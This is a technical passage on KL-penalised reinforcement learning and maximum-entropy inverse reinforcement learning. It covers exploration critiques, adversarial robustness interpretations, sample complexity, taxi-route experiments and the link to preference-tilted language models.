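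The theory gives no reason to prefer KL, but both camps can accept a practical one. KL, like ordinary entropy, adds up over the steps of a sequence, so penalising each token gives the same policy as penalising whole answers. This is an advantage for a model that writes token by token and is rewarded on whole answers. Tsallis entropy and the chi-squared divergence, another candidate penalty, do not add up this way. For the same three answers, ignoring the base model, a Tsallis penalty at temperature 3 gives A, B and C probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3 when the policy picks whole answers. If B and C share a first token and the same penalty is applied at each token, A's probability becomes 1/9. With ordinary entropy, A's probability is 0.23 in both cases.

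### A bandit that a soft policy fails to explore

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu make a different objection in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. They argue that a reinforcement learning agent normally doesn't know its environment, and that the usual inference framework doesn't account for this lack of knowledge.

The example is a bandit, a problem with one state in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The other N − 2 actions give 1 − ε, just under 1. With more than a few rounds to play, the agent should try action 2 once. It loses nothing if the reward is +2. If the reward is −2, it loses 3 compared with action 1 and can avoid action 2 from then on. The expected regret, meaning the reward lost relative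 to an agent that knew the answer, is therefore 1.5.

Soft Q-learning uses expected rewards, so it treats action 2, whose expected reward is 0, as if its reward were known to be 0. A policy proportional to exp(expected reward/β) therefore gives action 2 the lowest probability. With ten actions and β = 1, the agent takes about 25 rounds on average to try it. Lowering the temperature β, which ought to bring the policy closer to optimal, makes the delay much longer, and raising it without limit only reduces the average delay to N rounds.

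The repair, K-learning, moves the exponential inside the average. The agent weights each action by the expected value of exp(Q/β) under its current beliefs about Q. For action 2 that is ½(e^(2/β) + e^(−2/β)), which at β = 1 is 3.76, more than the 2.72 for action 1. The probabilities of trying action 2 in the first round, with ten actions and ε = 0.001, are:

| Temperature | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
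|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.999 |

This is the same log-average of exponentials that overvalued a gamble when conditioning on success. In that case the average was over chance outcomes, and the agent could learn nothing about the next roll from a lucky one. Optimism is useful here because the average is over what the agent doesn't know, and one trial settles that permanently. Gains in later rounds then make up for any reward the agent loses by being optimistic at first.

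In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus to each action's reward, which shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action, and sets the temperature by a schedule. On the bandit, its regret is at most 2.2. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it, has a regret of 2. O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested K-learning, Thompson sampling and soft Q-learning on DeepSea, a grid where the only large reward lies at the end of an unbroken series of moves that each carry a small penalty. Soft Q-learning failed to scale to large grids, both with tables and with neural networks, while the other two succeeded.

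Tarbouriech and colleagues go further and define a real posterior over optimality as the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the optimal policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. An example is a corridor of L states where each step to the right gives a small negative reward, the agent can leave at any point, and the last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Moving right is the optimal action with probability ½ in every state, but an agent that flips a fresh coin in each state, which is how soft Q-learning behaves, needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end. Only leaving at once or going all the way can be optimal, so an agent that has already taken one step right should continue. Conditioning on the earlier actions having been optimal makes it do so, which reduces the expected number of attempts to two.

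Computing this posterior is intractable in general, so VAPOR approximates it by solving a concave optimisation problem. That problem again includes an entropy term, with a separate temperature for each state and action that falls as uncertainty falls. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version needed about half as many frames as a standard agent to reach that agent's peak score, and about two-thirds as many as an agent with a fixed entropy bonus to reach that agent's peak. The objection thus comes from people who want more Bayesian inference and reject a fixed temperature that ignores what the agent knows.

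### KL as insurance against a wrong reward

A penalty can also stand for distrust of the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, start from the observation that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does not maximise expected utility, and show that it does solve certain problems in which the reward varies. The argument for KL is short. For any policy π,

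β KL(π‖π₀) = max over Δ of Σ π(y) Δ(y), subject to Σ π₀(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

To prove it, write w(y) = π₀(y) exp(Δ(y)/β), so that w sums to at most one. Then Σ π Δ equals β KL(π‖π₀) minus β Σ π log(π/w). By Gibbs' inequality the last sum is at least zero, and it is zero when w = π, that is, when Δ = β log(π/π₀). Substituting into the penalised objective gives

J(π) = min over allowed Δ of Σ π(y) [r(y) − Δ(y)]

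So a policy's penalised reward, J(π), is its expected reward after an adversary with a limited budget has subtracted Δ from the rewards. The tilted policy has the best worst-case expected reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this for KL and a wider family of divergences, and notes that the policy earns at least J(π) under every reward function the adversary could choose.

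In the three-answer example at β = 1, the adversary subtracts −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44, which makes every answer worth 0.56, or log Z. The agent is then indifferent among the answers, as players are at the equilibrium of a game. If the agent always answered C, the adversary could use its entire budget on C and subtract 3.00, leaving −1.00.

Lowering the reward of an answer y by Δ uses up π₀(y) exp(Δ/β) of the adversary's budget, so the same reduction uses less of the budget on a rare answer. The tilted policy therefore protects most against errors on text that the base model seldom writes, where a learned reward has the least data behind it. But the budget stops the adversary from lowering the average reward under the base model, since by Jensen's inequality the average of Δ under π₀ can't be positive. The set of errors covered depends only on β and π₀. Nobody has measured whether the mistakes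 of an actual reward model fall inside that set, and the guarantee doesn't hold if they don't.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot to push a puck to a goal without obstacles, then added a barrier. The standard policy always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got round it. Their proof of robustness to changed dynamics is more limited than this example suggests, because it requires training on a deliberately pessimistic version of the reward, and the robustness appears only when the entropy term has a fairly large weight.

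They also concluded that the method is not robust for the reward it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to the use of entropy without a base distribution. With n actions, the constraint on reward changes Δ is then Σ exp(Δ/β) ≤ 1, but the sum is already n when every reward is unchanged. Using KL from a uniform policy multiplies the sum by 1/n, so the original reward satisfies the constraint. The two objectives have the same optimal policy and differ only in what one can guarantee about it.

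The adversarial reading also applies to penalties other than KL. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that any convex penalty on a state's action probabilities is equivalent to a worst case over some set of rewards. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which errors in the reward to guard against.

### When a tilt is a true posterior

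Defenders of the inference view have a good answer to the exploration objection, at least for language models. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms derived from that view can do extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. A developer who trains against a frozen reward model has no unknown environment to explore, since the transitions and the scores are both fixed. Training still has to sample the high-scoring answers, and an answer with a base probability of one in a million will take about a million samples to appear. The objection applies in full again if people keep rating new outputs and the developer refits the reward model, because the policy then determines which outputs the reward model is trained on.

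The complaint about the scale of the reward survives all of this. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, gives the condition under which it would go away. Suppose that a penalised update is exactly a Bayesian posterior within one fixed joint distribution over outputs and signals, so that the signal z is something that really occurs. Then for a single choice of output,

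r(y) − β log Z = β log [P(y|z) / P(y)]

By Bayes' rule, the reward must equal β log P(z|y) plus a constant for the prompt, so the designer can no longer assign it freely. If raters approve A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 90%, conditioning on approval gives 0.52, 0.37 and 0.11, the same result as the rival likelihood at the start of this section. The matching rewards at β = 1 are 0, 0.69 and 1.10 relative to A, so rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would overstate the evidence. The temperature can also be interpreted in terms of approval. With r fixed as the log approval rate, β = 0.1 corresponds to conditioning on ten independent raters all approving.

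A shared joint distribution also constrains how different updates relate to each other. The posteriors for all values of a signal, weighted by how often each value occurs, must average to the base model. Suppose a developer tilts a model one way for formal requests and another way for casual ones. If both tilts make the same answer more likely, they can't both be posteriors. Ortega derives a further constraint by requiring future value to depend only on what is known, not on the order in which it was learned. The rewards for revising outputs given a signal then limit the rewards for revising beliefs about the signal given an output.

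Ordinary preference training does not meet the condition. Its rewards come from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, as an answer's reward rises, the probability that it beats a fixed reference answer levels off at one, while exp(r) keeps growing. Conditioning on a win against answer B in the example would give C a probability of 0.10, half what the exponential tilt gives it. The tilted language model is therefore a posterior for a stipulated event. One can still reason with it as a posterior, but the comparisons don't establish how far to tilt.

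### How many samples the penalised problem needs

Whatever one calls the penalty, it changes how hard the problem is to learn. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that knows the rewards but not the transitions, and can ask a simulator for a random next state after any action. There are K pairs of state and action, and the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). The method is simple: estimate the transition probabilities by counting, then solve the soft Bellman equations as if the estimates were true. To come within ε of the best penalised value, it needs about

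K H³ / (ε max{ε, β})

samples, up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term K H. No algorithm can do substantially better when ε is small enough. Without the penalty the figure is K H³/ε². At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the penalised problem thus takes about a tenth as many samples. Earlier guarantees that improved with β had grown with H⁵.

The gain comes from the fact that a tilted policy changes smoothly with its value estimates. An error of δ in the values Q can make an ordinary greedy agent pick the wrong action and lose about δ, but a soft-optimal agent loses only about δ²/β once δ is below the temperature β. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the penalty, since the two agents have different objectives. Someone who adds the penalty only to approximate the unpenalised optimum has to set β well below ε, which removes the advantage.

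Liu also gives a reason to prefer the variational posterior to the exact one, besides the risk-seeking that exact conditioning produces. The identity that equates a policy's shortfall with β times its KL divergence from the optimum also holds for whole trajectories, so learning to act well and learning the variational posterior are the same task. Learning the exact posterior takes a number of samples exponential in H/β. In a small simulated example with H/β up to 20, the variational policy's error was below 0.1 with eight samples per pair. Estimates of the exact posterior stayed far off until the number of samples was of order e^(H/2β), which is about 22,000 at H/β = 20.

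Plain text generation avoids this burden because it has no transitions to learn. The results are only suggestive for models that use tools or hold conversations, because Liu's theorems cover only problems small enough to list every state and exclude agents that must gather data by acting.

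## The view that behaviour reveals reward: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Control as inference derives behaviour from a reward, but often nobody can write the reward down. A taxi driver trades off time, fuel, tolls and stress without putting numbers on them, yet a GPS log can record every route the driver took. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains such a record. Kalman, who first noticed the match between estimation and control, studied this question before it had that name. He asked in 1964 when a linear controller is optimal for some cost function.

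### Many rewards and many matching policies

A record of behaviour does not determine the reward behind it. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues had two earlier approaches to this problem to build on. One, maximum margin planning, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every alternative by a clear margin. But real drivers are inconsistent, and there may be no reward that makes all their routes optimal.

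Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had aimed to match the demonstrator's performance, which doesn't require finding the true reward. Their method assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum θ·f, where θ is a list of unknown weights and f is a list of the state's features. For a road segment, the features could include its length and speed limit. The reward of a whole path ζ is θ·f(ζ), where the feature counts f(ζ) are the sums of the features along the path. A policy with the same average feature counts as the demonstrator therefore earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

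But many policies can match the same average. Suppose three routes to an airport have one, two and three left turns, and a driver's trips average 1.5 turns. The driver could get that average by splitting trips equally between the first two routes, or by taking the first route three-quarters of the time and the third route the rest. One policy never uses the third route and the other never uses the second, but the average gives no reason to exclude either route.

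### Maximum entropy over paths

Ziebart and colleagues choose, among all the distributions over paths that match the feature counts, the one with the highest entropy. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the features don't supply. Write f̃ for the demonstrator's average feature counts, and suppose for now that transitions are deterministic. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

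Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint: a vector θ with one entry per feature, and λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

The weights θ are the multipliers that enforce feature matching. Although the original problem contained no reward, we can read them as one because they enter the path probabilities exactly as a reward enters a tilt. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.718 times as likely. The resulting distribution is the tilted policy with a base that weights all paths equally. It has no temperature β because changing β would only rescale θ.

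In the airport example, the solution is θ = −0.83 per left turn, which gives the three routes probabilities of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. This distribution has an entropy of 0.90 nats, compared with 0.69 and 0.56 for the two policies above.

To find the weights in general, substitute the solution back into the Lagrangian. What remains is log Z(θ) − θ·f̃, which has to be minimised over θ. With the sign reversed, this is the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths:

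L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

So the maximum-entropy weights are also the maximum-likelihood weights for the exponential model, and the gradient of L is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. With θ = 0 in the example, all three routes are equally likely and the expected number of turns is 2. The gradient is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the weight on turns falls until the expected number reaches 1.5. L is concave, so any maximum that gradient ascent reaches is global.

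The two derivations support different conclusions about the driver. In the first, the exponential distribution matches some averages and assumes as little else as possible, so drivers need not choose at random or even have a reward. The second assumes that the driver samples routes with probability exponential in their reward. Only the second justifies calling θ the driver's preferences, and it needs evidence about drivers that the entropy argument doesn't provide.

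The method can include a base model in the same way. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) keep the same feature constraints but minimise the KL divergence from a reference distribution instead of maximising entropy. A reference based only on the environment's transitions gives the model of Ziebart and colleagues. Adding a baseline policy π₀ to the reference gives relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning (2011). In a deterministic environment, the path probabilities under this second method are proportional to π₀(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)), which is the formula for a preference-tilted language model.

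### The backward and forward passes

A city has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm finds the expected feature counts in two passes. The backward pass is the message calculation from control as inference, with θ·f(s) as the reward and no base policy. It starts from Z = 1 at the destination and gives each state s the total weight Z(s) of all the ways to finish from there. The probability of an action is its share of that weight, P(a|s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s). The forward pass then puts all the probability on the starting state and moves it along the network:

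D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ Σ D_t(s) P(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

where the sums run over states s and actions a. Adding up D_t(s) over time gives D(s), the expected number of visits to s, and the expected feature counts are Σ D(s) f(s). One subtracts these from f̃, adjusts θ, and repeats both passes until the difference is small enough.

### Competition between paths and between actions

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the model with a map on which three equally good paths lead from A to B. Let paths 1 and 2 share a road out of A and split at a junction J, while path 3 goes straight to B. With all rewards at zero, the backward pass gives Z(B) = 1, Z(J) = 2 and Z(A) = 3. Two-thirds of the probability goes toward J and splits evenly there, so each path gets a third.

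Earlier Bayesian methods modelled single actions, making the probability of each action proportional to exp Q*(s, a), where Q* is the value of the best possible continuation. Both roads out of A have equally good continuations, so each has probability one half, and the three paths have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. On the way back from B, where three roads leave the same junction, the model assigns each a probability of one third.

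This happens because the action model compares a path only with the other actions at each junction, not with paths that branched off earlier. Researchers who label sequences of text call this label bias. It can make the best path less probable than a worse one. Suppose path 3 has reward 0 and J leads to three endings with rewards 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The action model gives path 3 a probability of 0.38 and the best path only 0.22. The path model gives path 3 a probability of 0.18 and the best path 0.29. Fitting rewards with the action model is also harder, because its likelihood can have several local optima.

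Equal thirds are not always better, though. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most people would call them one route, and 50/25/25 looks more sensible. Dividing one option into two gives it extra probability, as with the two buttons that did nothing in the discussion of control as inference. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

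Ziebart and colleagues tested the path model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. They treated the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic Markov decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move at an intersection. The records yielded about 13,000 trips. After dropping about 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403.

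Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights. The 22 features recorded miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes, and counts of five kinds of turn. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from only its start and end.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
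| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model's weights, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report the differences as significant at the 1% level. Most of its gain over the fastest route comes from learning weights at all, since the action model's weights already deliver 5.4 of the 6.4 percentage points. The path model's advantage over the action model is larger in log-probability, where a difference of 1.06 nats means it gave a typical route about 2.9 times the probability. Ziebart and colleagues describe these routes as training trips in one place and withheld trips in another. Log-probability also bears most directly on the theory, because a model can rank one route correctly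 and still assign bad probabilities to the others.

A full distribution over routes also lets us infer a driver's destination from part of a trip. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination given the streets driven so far is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of those streets given that destination. A driver who heads west has taken a very inefficient route to anywhere in the east, so the eastern destinations lose nearly all their probability.

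Snoswell and colleagues later compared the 2008 algorithm with their own exact version on 19,359 taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, over a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact version predicted routes better than a rule that always takes the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm matched only about a tenth as much distance as that rule and did no better than random weights. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh result. One difference is that Ziebart and colleagues had restricted training to a class of reasonably good paths, for speed and to limit cycles, which may have kept approximation errors small. The exponential path model does well in both cities, but the 2008 two-pass algorithm needs more care than its original description suggests.

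### Why chance requires a different entropy

The derivation above relied on road networks being close to deterministic. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 multiplied exp(θ·f(ζ)) by the transition probabilities along the path and normalised, assuming that chance had a limited effect on behaviour. This gives the same distribution as exact conditioning on success, so it also treats favourable transitions as more likely than they are.

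The optimism distorts the reward inferred in an inverse problem. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which a long road always reaches a goal and a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. If the goal is worth 1, the disaster −100, and the extra time on the long road −1, then the long road has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and a successful shortcut has a weight of ½e = 1.36. The path model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of 0.58, although its expected reward is −49.5. If we observe a driver who takes the long road 99% of the time, and hold the other rewards fixed, the model fits only if the long road's reward is 4.9 instead of 0. This wrongly attributes the driver's caution to a preference for the long road.

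The forward pass of the 2008 algorithm partly hides the problem because it propagates probability using the true transition probabilities. Snoswell and colleagues prove that its feature counts are therefore wrong for the model. In their example, every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass gives all states equal visits, whatever the reward, while the path distribution gives more visits to states with high rewards. No real agent could visit those states more often, so the forward pass describes behaviour correctly, but the gradient computed from it is wrong.

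Correcting the gradient helped considerably on a slippery four-by-four grid with holes to avoid. Snoswell and colleagues measured how much value an agent loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one, and found a loss of 634 for the original algorithm and 55 for the exact one. The remaining loss came from demonstrations in which an optimal agent had slipped and failed, which happened about 18% of the time. When they kept only the successful demonstrations, the loss fell to zero, which fits a model that treats outcomes as if the agent had chosen them. They compared the exact algorithm only with versions of the 2008 one, not with the causal model that Ziebart developed to handle chance.

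### Causal entropy

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) traced the fault to the choice of entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of one part for the actions and one for the transitions. Maximising this sum favours actions simply because their outcomes are uncertain. Using the entropy of the actions given all the states doesn't help, since that conditions each action on later states, which an agent can't know when it acts.

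The causal entropy conditions each action only on what has already happened:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1})

The double bar comes from information theory, where the same quantity describes communication channels with feedback. In a Markov decision process with rewards that add up over steps, the policy needs to depend only on the current state, so the causal entropy is the expected sum of −log π(a_t|s_t).

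The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy whose expected feature counts equal f̃, with the transition probabilities held at their true values. Its Lagrangian is

E_π[Σ −log π(a_t|s_t)] + θ·(E_π[Σ f(s_t, a_t)] − f̃)

For fixed θ, the terms that depend on the policy are its expected reward plus its entropy. Solving backwards from the last step, as in the variational repair, gives the soft Bellman equations with θ·f(s, a) as the reward and a constant base, and the policy is again exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In the shortcut example, Q is −49.5 for the shortcut and 0 for the long road, so we no longer need to infer an extra reward for the long road to explain why a driver avoids the shortcut. In control as inference, the same equations came from keeping the transitions fixed in the posterior. Here they follow from the choice of causal entropy, which builds in the same prior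 knowledge that an agent chooses its actions but doesn't control their random outcomes.

The result still has a likelihood interpretation. By the soft Bellman equations, log π(a_t|s_t) equals the reward at step t, plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. When one sums over a trajectory and averages over many demonstrations, the values cancel in pairs, apart from the first. With r_θ for the reward, this leaves

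L(θ) = E_demo[Σ r_θ(s_t, a_t)] − E_demo[V(s₁)]

∇L(θ) = E_demo[Σ ∇r_θ] − E_π[Σ ∇r_θ]

For a linear reward, ∇r_θ is the feature vector, and the gradient is again observed minus expected feature counts. Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation requires the demonstrations to follow the true transition probabilities, which a small sample does only roughly. If transitions are deterministic, the model reduces to the path model, with Z = exp V(s₁).

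The 2010 paper also proves that the maximum causal entropy policy has the lowest worst-case loss when used to predict actions one at a time. The loss for each action is the negative log of the probability assigned to it, and the worst case is taken over all true policies that match the feature counts. The 2008 treatment of random transitions has no such guarantee.

The experiments in that paper used simulated demonstrators. In one, three agents chased and fled from each other on a four-by-four grid where moves could fail, and the causal model predicted their actions consistently better than the older model across six settings. In another, a mechanic diagnosed a car that would not start, with unknown weights on the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The causal model predicted the mechanic's tests and repairs better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth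 of the training data. The demonstrators in both experiments followed near-optimal plans for a fixed reward with some randomness added, so the results do not establish that people behave this way.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had these equations two decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust modelled Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace an engine. Replacing it early wastes money, and waiting risks a breakdown. Rust inferred Zurcher's costs from the maintenance records. Dynamic discrete choice models like his add to each option's value a random shock that the decision-maker sees and the researcher does not. If the shocks are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing action a is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and the expected value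 of the best option is V(s) plus a constant of about 0.58.

The two approaches interpret the randomness differently. In Rust's model, Zurcher never errs, and his choices look inconsistent only because the researcher lacks some of his information, such as an odd noise from one engine. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers usually treat the same randomness as mistakes or as their own uncertainty. Two equally good options together have a soft value log 2 higher than either one alone. This bonus is a real gain for Zurcher, because a second option might turn out better on the day, but not for someone who merely errs. Data on choices alone can't distinguish the two interpretations when both give the same probabilities, even though they differ on how well off the person is.

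### Rewards from neural networks

The early methods needed hand-picked features and a model of the environment, and they had to solve the control problem completely after every change to the weights. Later work removed these requirements one at a time.

Features were the easiest part to replace. The likelihood gradient is the difference between observed and expected visits to each state, multiplied by the derivative of that state's reward. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) therefore used a neural network as the reward and passed this difference back through it as the error signal. One test used a grid of red and blue cells. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No single cell carries much information about this reward, and a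 linear model could not represent it. The network recovered it with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations, even though 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. On an easier benchmark, the network needed more demonstrations than a Gaussian-process method to perform equally well.

The original entropy argument doesn't apply to a non-linear reward, because there is no longer a fixed list of features to match. Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood argument still holds and that the method still seems to work well in practice. The method's justification then depends more heavily on the assumption that demonstrators choose at random, with probability proportional to exponentiated value.

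### Guided cost learning and adversarial networks

Robots raise the other two problems. Their states are continuous, nobody has an exact model of how they interact with objects, and solving the control problem once is already hard. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact partition function with an estimate from samples. If M paths come from a known distribution q, then

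Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

Dividing by q corrects for q producing some paths more often than others. Finn and colleagues show that omitting this correction, as some earlier work did, gives an inconsistent estimate and fails to recover good rewards. The corrected estimate is still unreliable if q seldom produces the paths with the largest exp(r). The best q is proportional to exp(r), which is the soft-optimal policy. The method therefore alternates between updating the reward using the current samples and improving q with a few steps of reinforcement learning on the new reward. Because the correction accounts for an imperfect q, the policy never has to be optimal.

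Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise the method can keep raising the reward of a demonstrated path that q never produces, which improves the fit without increasing the estimate of Z. With these measures, a PR2 robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack, using a neural-network reward without hand-designed features. When a task is too complex to learn a reward that is good everywhere from a few demonstrations, they recommend keeping the policy that training produced, because it may be useful even if the reward is not good enough to train a new one.

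The alternation resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, show that for one form of discriminator the two are mathematically equivalent. For data with density p and a generator with density q, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), the probability that a sample is real. Replace the unknown p with the maximum-entropy model:

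D(τ) = [exp(r(τ))/Z] / [exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

Training this discriminator fits r and Z. The value of Z that minimises its loss is the sampling estimate above, and at that value the gradient for the reward equals the likelihood gradient. A generator trained on log(1 − D) − log D has the loss

E_q[log q(τ) − r(τ)] + log Z

so it maximises reward plus entropy. Equivalently, it minimises the reverse KL to the distribution that the reward defines.

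The construction requires a generator whose probabilities one can compute, so one could skip the reward and fit the policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which roboticists call behavioural cloning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue for learning a reward when the policy has limited capacity. If a policy can't represent the data exactly, maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL, makes it spread probability over everything it has seen and some of what lies between. The adversarial policy minimises the reverse KL to a more flexible reward model, so it tends to avoid bad behaviour but leave out some good behaviour. Small errors also compound under cloning, since one mistake puts a robot in a state that no demonstration covered. Neither argument guarantees that learning a reward works better than cloning for language models, where the evidence is more mixed.

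### Adversarial IRL and inverse soft-Q learning

Judging whole trajectories turned out to work poorly. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a discriminator that judges one state and action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)]

where f is now a learned function. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can do no better than ½, and f(s, a) equals log π(a|s). For a soft-optimal demonstrator that is Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. An advantage already contains the consequences of the action in the training environment, so it is a poor reward for a different one. The remedy is to write f as

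f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

where h can absorb the value function, leaving g as the reward. The terms in h are a case of reward shaping, which does not change the soft-optimal policy. Fu and colleagues report that rewards learned this way allowed them to train policies under significantly changed dynamics, where earlier methods did much worse.

Gleave and Toyer give four conditions under which g equals the true reward up to a constant. The true reward must depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic, training must reach its global optimum, and any two states must be linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair shares a predecessor. A grid on which the agent must move at every step fails the last condition, because if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, a black square and a white square never share a predecessor. Letting the agent stay put fixes this.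 Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard benchmarks meet the condition. The wider limits on recovering rewards also apply to every method here.

They also warn that a good benchmark score can be weak evidence that a method learned anything about the reward. In Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce hopping that looks competent. Some network designs force the learned reward to be positive until the episode ends, so a method that uses one can score well on such a task whatever the demonstrations contain.

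According to *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon derived an adversarial imitation method by putting a particular penalty on the reward function, but deliberately skipped recovering a reward because they were interested only in the policy.

*IQ-Learn* (2021) removes the separate reward model in a different way. For a fixed policy π, each reward function corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function. Going from the reward to Q means solving the soft Bellman equation, but going back takes only a subtraction:

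r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where V(s) = Σ π(a|s)[Q(s, a) − log π(a|s)]. One can therefore write the objective of inverse reinforcement learning in terms of Q and optimise that directly, without solving for a policy each time the reward changes. At the solution, Q determines the policy through exp(Q − V), and the subtraction gives the reward. The first section did the same for a single choice when it solved the formula for the tilted policy for its reward. But the subtraction uses the transition probabilities of the environment in which the demonstrator acted, so when these are unknown, errors in estimating the next state's value become errors in the reward.

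## How both routes lead to a tilted language model

In its original form, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts from a distribution that weights all paths equally. For text, the obvious replacement for this distribution is a language model. With that one change, the inverse problem has the same solution as KL-penalised fine-tuning.

### Maximum entropy with a base model

Let f(y) be the features of an answer y, and let f̃ be the averages that the answers should have. Among all distributions P with these averages, choose the one closest to the base model:

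minimise KL(P‖π₀), subject to Σ P(y) f(y) = f̃ and Σ P(y) = 1

The Lagrangian calculation for maximum entropy carries over, with log [P(y)/π₀(y)] in place of log P(y), and gives

P(y) = π₀(y) exp(θ·f(y)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ π₀(y) exp(θ·f(y))

This is the tilted policy for the reward βθ·f(y). If π₀ is uniform, it is the solution of Ziebart and colleagues.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) used this form for robots in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because a few demonstrations give only an estimate of f̃, they let each feature's average miss its target by up to a small tolerance εᵢ. They then maximise θ·f̃ − log Z(θ) − Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|, whose gradient is again observed minus expected features, with a correction of size εᵢ. A feature whose average differs from the model's by less than its tolerance gets a weight of exactly zero. The derivation does not require the demonstrator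 to be optimal.

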